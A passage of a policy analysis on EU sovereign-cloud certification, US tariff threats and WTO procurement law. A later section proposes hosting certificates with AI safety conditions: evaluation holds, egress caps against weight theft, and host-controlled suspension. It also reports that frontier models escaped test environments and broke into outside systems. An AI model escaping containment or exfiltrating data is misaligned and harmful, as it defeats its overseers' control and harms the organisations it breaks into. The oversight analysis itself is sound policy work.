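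The same list includes China, which requires foreign companies to provide cloud services through Chinese partners. That rule covers China's whole market, whereas Google and Microsoft can still sell their own clouds to almost any French company. S3NS and Bleu do look rather like the Chinese partnerships.

Some American groups advised USTR against parts of this approach. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wanted EUCS on the list but opposed retaliatory tariffs. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the list a value judgement in its *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* and complained that for years the list had included policies that do not explicitly discriminate.

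### The trade deal and the tariff threats

The two sides had seemed to settle the matter in August 2025, when they committed in the *Joint Statement Between the United States and the European Union* (2025) to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would make online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. The statement does not mention cloud certificates, and the German Marshall Fund (2025) pointed out that it is not legally binding.

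Another clause commits both sides to negotiate mutual recognition on cybersecurity. If this ever covered cloud services, a US body's tests might count towards a European certificate. It would help little with SecNumCloud's ownership ceilings, because a company can't meet those by passing technical tests.

The two sides soon disagreed about the terms of their deal. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said it contained "language about no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). The joint statement contains no such language. In April 2026 Greer acknowledged that he and the Commission understood "unjustified" differently. He said that if US companies could not operate freely in Europe, "we will control European service providers in the United States". The transcript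 is in IELP Blog's *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026).

USTR had already named possible targets in mid-December, including SAP and Mistral (Fortune, 2025) and Capgemini (The Jakarta Post, 2025). Capgemini owns half of Bleu, SAP owns Delos, and Mistral supplied part of the Proximus bid that won a share of the Commission's cloud contract. USTR was complaining about lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives in general, so it probably did not choose these companies for their cloud business. But restrictions on them would hurt some of the firms that Europe relies on to run or replace US technology.

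The legal tool would most likely be section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets USTR investigate a foreign practice, decide for itself whether it is unreasonable and burdens US commerce, and impose tariffs, fees or other restrictions. It has become more important since February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down tariffs the president had imposed under emergency powers. But Greer told a House hearing on 16 April that each investigation needs a policy official, one or two lawyers and a political appointee, and that he would need money to hire them.

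At that hearing, Representative Ben Cline named the Cloud and AI Development Act among EU measures that disproportionately target US companies, seven weeks before the Commission published it. Greer replied that his office was compiling an inventory of such laws. When the proposal came out in June, a technology industry lobby group called its two highest levels "closed-market requirements" (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*).

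The actual threats of 2026 were about other things:

- In May, USTR welcomed EU legislation cutting tariffs on US goods but said that Brussels still had to deal with non-tariff barriers, according to Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026).
- In June, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that were planning new taxes on digital services, as Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports.
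- In July, he announced a section 301 investigation after the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to Ingham (2026), in *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*.

The July investigation had apparently not begun by 28 November, when a Townhall opinion article, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), urged Trump to open it formally and listed sovereign-cloud contracts among Europe's offences.

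In a different investigation, USTR had gone further and on 25 November proposed tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods because of excess manufacturing capacity, with an alternative rate of 20% if it finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory, according to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Hearings begin on 25 January 2027. The findings don't concern cloud computing, but USTR could perhaps treat the EU's promise on digital barriers as one of those commitments.

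Washington has so far treated cloud rules as one grievance on a long list, well behind taxes and fines. A likely reason is that the rules cost US companies little. Google and Microsoft earn money from S3NS and Bleu, so they might have mixed feelings about a trade war to abolish the certificate. There is little sign that the pressure changed French policy. The prime minister signed the decree implementing article 31 two weeks after USTR published its complaint.

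### What procurement law allows

The US can make a respectable legal case as well as use tariffs. The US and the EU are both parties to the WTO's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* (2012), which requires each party to treat suppliers from the others no less favourably than its own. Article IV also forbids treating one locally established supplier worse than another because of its "degree of foreign affiliation or ownership".

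Suppose a French ministry needs a cloud service to store a list of prison officers' home addresses, and Microsoft's French subsidiary bids. The ministry rejects the bid because the service has no certificate, and the service can't get one because its owner is American. Article IV appears to prohibit this if the agreement covers the purchase. It covers only purchases above a minimum value, and only for the public bodies and services that each party has listed. If the agreement applies, France would need one of two exceptions.

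The first exception, in article III:1, is for security. A party may take any action "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but the action must relate to buying arms or to procurement that is "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". A defence ministry's planning system would easily qualify. The prison officers' addresses might, and a register of applications for social housing almost certainly would not.

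The second exception, in article III:2, covers more subjects but is harder to satisfy. It allows measures necessary to protect public order or safety, life or health, or intellectual property. A party can't rely on its own judgement alone that a measure is necessary. It also may not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation or use the measure as a disguised restriction on trade.

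The harm test in France's 2023 circular, which article 31 adopted, covers almost the same interests as this list. It was probably written with the agreement or a similar text in mind. The broader 2021 doctrine would have been much harder to defend.

The argument would then be about necessity. The United States could say that encryption with customer-held keys protects data without excluding anyone. France could answer that such keys are impractical for a system in constant use and don't prevent a shutdown. France has the stronger argument for its most sensitive data. The weakness in its case is that the ownership ceilings apply to all non-EU owners alike. ANSSI would disqualify a provider in which a Swiss company held a 30% stake, whether or not Switzerland has a law like the CLOUD Act. CADA is easier to defend on this point because it has an exception for associated countries.

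The agreement also bans "offsets", meaning conditions that encourage local development, such as domestic content and "the licensing of technology". France therefore could not openly require Google to license its software to a French company as a condition of a contract. ANSSI limits who may own and operate the service but has never required licensing, which is how Google chose to meet those limits. A US lawyer could reply that the effect is the same. The plan in CADA to award up to 15 of 120 points for European technology looks more vulnerable, because buyers may not even "take account of" an offset when they compare bids. The two exceptions apply here too, but it is hard to see how preferring European technology in innovative services is necessary for public order.

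BSA and ITIF relied mainly on another treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services. BSA argued that France had promised full market access for computer services without reservations. The agreement's rules on market access and equal treatment don't apply to services that governments buy for their own use, so they offer little help against article 31. The rules would matter much more if a law required private banks or energy companies to use certified providers. The precedent BSA cites, a 2009 ruling against China's restrictions on distributing foreign publications and films, concerned commercial trade.

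Trade law may have influenced Brussels more than the tariff threats did. Techzine observes that CADA sets no explicit barrier to US hyperscalers, and that setting one would have been a "legal minefield". The Commission justifies its higher levels on grounds of public order, which fits this reading. A section 301 investigation is useful to Washington because USTR can find a practice unreasonable without first showing that it breaks a treaty.

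### What an ally can demand but not enforce

France can demand that a US company refuse a US court order, but it can't protect the company from the penalty for refusing. It can write a duty to supply updates into a contract, but the supplier would still have to stop if Washington banned the updates. It can demand that the company disclose every US intelligence directive, but US law may require the company to keep the directive secret. In each case, European authorities could only punish the company after the data or the service was gone.

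Conditions that a company fulfils in advance are much easier to enforce. By the time an order reaches Google, S3NS already has the keys and the trained staff in France, so Google has no keys to hand over. CADA's requirement for a tested plan to replace foreign software works the same way, and so would a copy of the code that a European operator has learned to build and repair.

Excluding a supplier regarded as hostile is simpler. If the Commission designated a country as dangerous under its proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act, the authorities would need to find equipment from that country's suppliers and have it removed. They would need nothing further from the suppliers, and the main cost would be replacing the equipment.

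S3NS, on the other hand, needs Google's help every day. Its largely automated checks on updates are reasonable for a supplier that is mostly honest but might one day receive an unwelcome order, though they would be reckless if the supplier were trying to slip something past them. Europe can therefore use licensing only with companies it broadly trusts, and it has to keep the terms attractive enough for them to stay.

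In the joint statement, the EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of US AI chips and planned to align its technology security rules with American ones. The two sides agreed to cooperate against unfair public procurement in third countries. This limits how far the EU can go in treating US ownership as a danger without undermining its other goals.

Because the US and Europe are allies, they can negotiate about the cause of the problem. A data-access agreement under the CLOUD Act would give companies a clear right to object to some US orders, and Congress could limit the use of sanctions against services in allied countries. Greer told the House hearing that he wanted Congress, not foreign governments, to decide how American technology companies are controlled. Europe's rules on cloud ownership are largely a response to laws Congress has already passed, so Congress could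 remove much of the justification for the rules by changing those laws.

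## Whether these instruments could carry AI safety conditions

Nobody seems to have proposed using a sovereign cloud certificate to impose AI safety conditions, meaning requirements that reduce harm from a model's own capabilities or behaviour. SecNumCloud and the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) mainly address foreign control and ordinary security. A cloud that protected its customers' data from foreign governments could be certified even if it hosted a model that helps amateurs break into hospitals' computer systems.

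The European Commission treats AI safety and sovereignty as matters for separate laws. When it proposed CADA, it wrote that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, protects health, safety and fundamental rights but does not cover sovereignty. CADA's criteria for cloud services mention AI mainly to stop foreign companies from training their systems on data from public bodies' use of the cloud.

Several SecNumCloud clauses would nevertheless need fairly little rewriting to cover a hosted AI model. No authority has drafted a certificate like the hypothetical one described below.

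### The nearest proposals

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments could regulate AI through cloud companies, because frontier models need data centres with tens of thousands of AI processors and few companies own such data centres. The companies would act as intermediaries, much as airlines do when governments make them check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them.

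The four roles proposed for cloud companies are to protect models from theft, keep records of who uses how much computing, verify what customers tell regulators, and enforce the rules by cutting off those who break them. Enforcement could include refusing to run a model that lacks a required licence, or shutting down an AI system that is out of control.

Heim and colleagues had very large customers in mind and left out services that offer ready-made models, such as the one S3NS plans for Gemini. *Beyond Training* (2026) extends the argument to these services because the companies that rent out computers for training also run finished models.

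Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight gets harder when the AI developer and the cloud company are the same firm or close partners, as they usually are for frontier AI. Google, for example, would be a poor inspector of its own Gemini models. S3NS would be a better one because Thales controls it, but it needs Google's updates and has good reason to maintain a good relationship with Google.

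In Australia, the debate is about what to demand from US companies that want to build data centres there. The Australian Financial Review (2026) published an argument for using the country's land and electricity grid to get enforceable commitments from AI companies. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026), a campaign group, asked for a moratorium on approving very large data centres and for an AI safety law. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* proposes requiring the companies to guarantee access to their models, a supply condition that has little to do with safety. According to Clayton Utz's *Nine governments, one rulebook*, the mandatory standards that Australian governments have agreed to develop cover energy, water, land use and support for skills.

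The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has proposed special zones with harmonised, faster rules for AI data centres, including rules on security. The proposal's main purpose is to get more data centres built.

### A draft certificate for hosting a frontier model

Suppose S3NS has a licensed copy of Gemini and the hospital in Lyon wants to use it. A hosting certificate could set four conditions, each adapted from a clause that ANSSI already applies to cloud providers.

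| Condition | Clause adapted | What an auditor could test today | What lacks a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold each new version until someone has evaluated it | 12.10, incoming software | Whether the host can keep a version out of service, and whether it installed the file that evaluators tested | Which results should lead to refusal |
| Control outgoing traffic | 12.14, outgoing data | Whether a test team can smuggle out a file the size of the weights or reach a forbidden address | How to spot harmful behaviour on permitted connections |
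| Give evaluators access | 15.2, audit rights | Whether the contract grants access and evaluators received it | How deep the access must go, and who is competent to evaluate |
| Report AI incidents | 16.2, security incidents | How quickly staff report a staged incident | What counts as an AI incident, and how serious it is |

A new version of a model is as easy to authenticate as other software. A computer can reduce a file of any size to a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, so S3NS could compare fingerprints to confirm that it was installing exactly what the evaluators had tested.

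Showing that a model is harmless is much harder. An inspector can read suspicious code, but nobody can reliably tell what a model can do by looking at its weights. Evaluators have to look for dangerous abilities by setting the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network. They can confirm an ability this way but can't rule it out, because the model may have failed only because they asked in the wrong way.

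The certificate would also have to define what counts as a new version. Developers can change what a model does without changing its weights, by giving it different instructions, filters or tools. A model that could only answer questions in May but can run programs in June should be evaluated again, even though the fingerprint of its weights is the same.

Heim and colleagues found that a cloud company can't yet confirm that a customer has run a particular evaluation without seeing the customer's code and data. S3NS would avoid this problem with Gemini because it would run the model itself, but the problem would return if the hospital rented machines and installed an open model on them.

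Controlling outgoing traffic should work quite well against theft of the weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight, and a page of plain text about 3,000 bytes. If S3NS's customers received a million pages a day, the model's normal daily output would be about three gigabytes. A thief limited to that volume would need about 11 months to get the weights out, even by replacing every answer with stolen data. A cap slightly above the normal volume would therefore stop a quick theft.

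It would work less well for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as running programs or visiting websites. Clause 12.14 covers what the infrastructure sends out, but an agent works for the customer and sends its traffic through the customer's connections, which the provider normally shouldn't inspect. The adapted clause would have to limit agents to addresses that the customer has approved. Even then, an agent with permission to email the hospital's suppliers could send them patients' files.

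OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their models had escaped the companies' own test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report. If S3NS tested a new model's hacking skills in its quarantine zone, it would be running the same kind of test that went wrong in those cases. It would first need to seal the zone so that the model could not get out, because today the zone mainly protects the service from Google's software.

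A host could use the audit rights in clause 15.2 to reject any model whose developer refused outside testing. Evaluators could work on the copy in France without Google seeing their questions. But they may need a version without safeguards to find out what the model can do once somebody gets past them, and only the developer can supply that version. ANSSI approves the firms that audit cloud security, though France apparently has no similar list of approved firms for evaluating AI models.

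Incident reporting would need the smallest change. SecNumCloud providers must already require their staff and suppliers to report every confirmed or suspected security incident, and must tell customers without delay. The adapted clause would add events such as an AI agent leaving the systems it was meant to use. Google would also have to tell S3NS if somebody found a way around Gemini's safeguards elsewhere. The security industry has common scales for rating software flaws, but no accepted one for a model that deceives its user or ignores an instruction.

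### Certifying the host instead of each model

A first SecNumCloud certificate takes two to three years. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new frontier models 17 days apart. June may have been unusually busy, but even if a leading model came out only every six weeks, 17 to 26 more would come out while the first was being certified. Its certificate would be useless by the time it arrived.

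S3NS's forecast of one month for each added service is much closer to workable. With six weeks between releases, customers would get each model 30 days late and have the newest one for 12 days before its successor came out. At June's pace, about 21 models would be released in a year, and a team that spent a month on each would clear only 12. The forecast is also for ordinary cloud services and includes no tests for dangerous abilities.

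Evaluators could save much of this time by starting before the release. The host would then only have to check the fingerprint and fit the model into its own systems, which might take days.

ANSSI faced a similar problem with software updates, which are too numerous to certify one by one. It examined S3NS's quarantine zone, procedures and staff, and left the decision on each update to the company. For AI, auditors could certify that a host can hold a model back, recognise the version that evaluators tested, contain the model and withdraw it. At the annual review, they could check the host's reasons for admitting or refusing a sample of models.

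A public institute or an approved laboratory could run the evaluation once, and every host in Europe could rely on the result, so a host such as S3NS would not need its own experts on biological weapons.

ANSSI's independent review after every major change could undo this advantage, because a powerful new model could well count as a major change. A hosting certificate should probably require the full review only for changes in the kind of system hosted, such as the host's first agent that can run programs.

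Certifying the host also has a weakness, because S3NS would earn money from new models and lose customers if it refused one that a competitor had admitted. A public authority would therefore have to decide which test results rule a model out. Until it did, an auditor could confirm that S3NS had followed its own rules, but not that the rules were strict enough. The framework Amazon wrote for its European cloud has the same problem.

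### When isolation prevents a recall

A developer that runs its own model can react quickly when something goes wrong. If a researcher found a trick that made Gemini explain how to disable a hospital's ventilators, Google could add a filter on its public cloud the same day. It could also look for customers who had used the trick, and withdraw the model if the filter failed.

At S3NS, Google could do none of this alone. The filter would be held in quarantine, records of customers' prompts would stay in France, and the model would keep running until S3NS's staff stopped it.

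CADA would make the separation stricter. From level 2 upwards, the European Commission would require hosts to block any remote feature of foreign software that could "materially tamper with or disrupt" a system, including during updates. If a model counts as software, a switch that let its developer turn it off remotely would be such a feature. A foreign-owned host would also have to prove that it could not comply with a foreign request to interrupt the service or degrade its quality. The criteria make no exception for safety, so a safer filter that refused more questions might well count as degrading the service.

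This strictness makes sense because a recall mechanism works the same way whoever orders its use. If Anthropic had been able to recall a copy in France for safety reasons, the US order of June 2026 could have forced the company to use the same mechanism. The order cited a risk of misuse, so a rule that allowed recalls "for safety" might not have blocked it.

Isolation also hides misuse from the developer. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses ways for a cloud company to look for misuse itself, such as automated checks on selected customers or searches for unusual computing patterns. A hacker might not use enough computing to stand out, though. If customers run their own models on rented hardware or do highly confidential work, checking the content might require better technology for processing data that the host can't see.

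### Giving the off switch to the host

The most promising remedy is to give the developer's emergency powers to the local operator. If Google found a dangerous flaw in Gemini, it would send S3NS a warning and the evidence. S3NS would reproduce the flaw in its quarantine zone and then restrict the model or switch it off. If S3NS refused, a European authority could order it to act. A political order from Washington would normally not be backed by a flaw that S3NS could reproduce, so S3NS could reject it.

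This procedure depends on S3NS having people who understand the evidence and on Google being willing to share it. Google might hesitate to send another company working instructions for an attack, and S3NS might be slow to act because its customers would complain about losing the model.

A time limit could help with such cases. S3NS could suspend a model for up to three days on the developer's word alone, and for longer only if a European authority agreed. The US government could exploit this rule to cause a three-day interruption, but not an 18-day one like the suspension of Fable 5. The rule would have to forbid a second suspension on the same grounds, or the government could repeat the order on the fourth day.

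A suspension would do less harm if the host had an older model ready, much as SecNumCloud requires providers to keep old software versions. The hospital in Lyon would then get somewhat worse summaries, which its doctors could probably tolerate for a few weeks. But the suspension would still be a real loss for a security team whose work older models couldn't do.

Filters could also go into service faster than models. They are often separate from the model's weights and much smaller, so S3NS might be able to test one in hours and remove it if it caused problems. S3NS could also send back information about misuse, after removing anything that identified patients.

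ANSSI requires providers to have a procedure for testing their plans to keep the service running in a crisis. A hosting certificate could also test how quickly they can suspend a model. Auditors would request the suspension without notice and time it. This would be one of the easiest conditions to check.

None of these remedies works for an open model that a customer has installed on rented machines. The host may not know which model is running there, and the developer cannot recall it. The host could remove the model from its own catalogue and warn customers, but it would usually have to let them decide whether to keep using it.

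### What the AI Act already requires

According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the AI Act's basic duties for developers of general-purpose models are to write technical documentation, inform the companies that build the model into their products, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of models that could cause large-scale harm must also evaluate those models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the models and the machines they run on from cyberattacks. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from these extra duties.

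These rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

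Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, which are most of the companies whose models S3NS, Bleu or the certified French clouds are likely to host.

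The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, subjects close to those of the draft certificate. According to Mondaq, a separate set sent to more than 30 companies was about training data and copyright. Arab48 says the requests to more than 30 companies were about safety, but Mondaq's account is more detailed.

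In October the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers models still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during tests but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to begin in December or January, five or six months after OpenAI disclosed its incident in July. That pace is normal for a fine but would be far too slow to stop a model that was causing harm.

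Most of the draft certificate would therefore repeat duties that developers already have. A host could avoid duplicate reports by accepting the developer's AI Act documents as evidence.

A hosting rule would be most useful where a company separate from the developer has sole control of the hosted model. If the Commission ordered Google to recall Gemini, Google could withdraw it from its public cloud but could not delete the copy at S3NS. The Act's duties on model developers may not bind S3NS, which would run Gemini but did not make it. The isolation that protects S3NS from an American shutdown could also delay a European recall. A hosting certificate could prevent this delay by requiring S3NS to carry out European orders.

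The host can also see things that the developer can't. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that developers' duties for the most capable models last throughout a model's life and cover its foreseeable use in agents. But developers typically know little about the harm that arises in a particular setting, and they would know even less in an isolated cloud. S3NS could notice that an agent kept trying to open files it had no permission to read. It could also confirm which version of the model was running, so regulators wouldn't have to rely on the developer's word.

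### How far a hosting rule would reach

A hosting rule would take effect only after a company had trained its model, probably in the United States. It could keep a dangerous model off certified European clouds, but it could not stop anyone from training the model or control how the developer used it internally. The break-ins of 2026 happened during developers' own tests, so a rule about hosting Gemini or Claude in France would not have prevented them.

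Customers could also get around the rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several others or take it to another country. The law requires a French ministry with sensitive data to use certified services, but a criminal can run an open model anywhere. *Beyond Training* cites the argument that capable open models have made control through a few large cloud companies partly obsolete.

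The market at stake is also small. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million under the AI Act, about seven times what French public bodies ordered through the state's cloud catalogue in 2025. If a certificate took Google months of work, Google might leave Gemini out rather than do that work for a market of this size.

Refusing a model would also hurt the side that refuses. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that a country with weaker AI than its adversaries accepts a security deficit, and that medium-sized powers can't build their own frontier models. If he is right, a French hosting rule that kept the best defensive tools away from hospitals could do more harm than good. Plans for international oversight often rely on a stronger incentive. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, countries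 would join partly to get advanced AI chips. European hosts have no chips to offer, and S3NS's own AI processors come from Nvidia.

These instruments can help with security. Before Google installs Gemini at S3NS, it will want proof that nobody can steal the weights. The US government might want the same proof before allowing the weights to leave the country. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that the useful question is which parts of frontier AI can go to which countries, and under what conditions. A certificate with strict rules on outgoing traffic and access to weights could be one of those conditions.

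Security conditions are the most promising place to start, because developers have reason to accept them, auditors can test much of what they require, and European customers might get licensed copies of AI models sooner. Conditions on dangerous capabilities would be harder to impose through hosting, because a developer that dislikes them loses little by staying away.

### Whether a neutral rule is easier to defend in trade law

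SecNumCloud's ownership caps are open to legal challenge under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which forbids treating a local supplier worse because its owners are foreign. A safety condition doesn't need to depend on ownership. S3NS could require the same evaluation for models from Google, Mistral and the Chinese company Moonshot, and reject any of them for the same result.

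A rule that a US company could satisfy without changing its owners, staff or headquarters would be harder to criticise as discriminatory, which is the most obvious complaint. In the dispute over the EU-wide cloud certificate, the think tank ECIPE called the draft "discriminatory" towards non-EU providers, according to ITPro's *‘Big three’ cloud providers face business overhaul to continue EU operations*.

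A challenge would still be possible. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would fall mainly on American companies, which make most of those models, and a US lawyer could argue that Europe had chosen the threshold with that in mind. The procurement agreement also restricts technical specifications that create unnecessary obstacles to trade. France would have to show that its tests measured a real danger, which would be hard while evaluators disagree about which results matter. A recognised international standard would help a great deal.

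Neutral wording offers less protection from political retaliation. The AI Act applies to developers wherever they are based, and the Commission also sent requests for information to Chinese companies. But Newsit reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with Washington, because Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American businesses.

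It would make sense to keep a safety certificate separate from SecNumCloud. If ANSSI added the AI conditions to the existing standard, only providers that met the ownership ceilings could qualify, and the safety rules would share the legal weaknesses described in section 19.6. A separate certificate would be open to Amazon's European cloud and to Microsoft's ordinary data centres, which serve far more customers than S3NS. Those companies can already update or withdraw their own models remotely, so they would not need the recall procedure that an isolated cloud requires.
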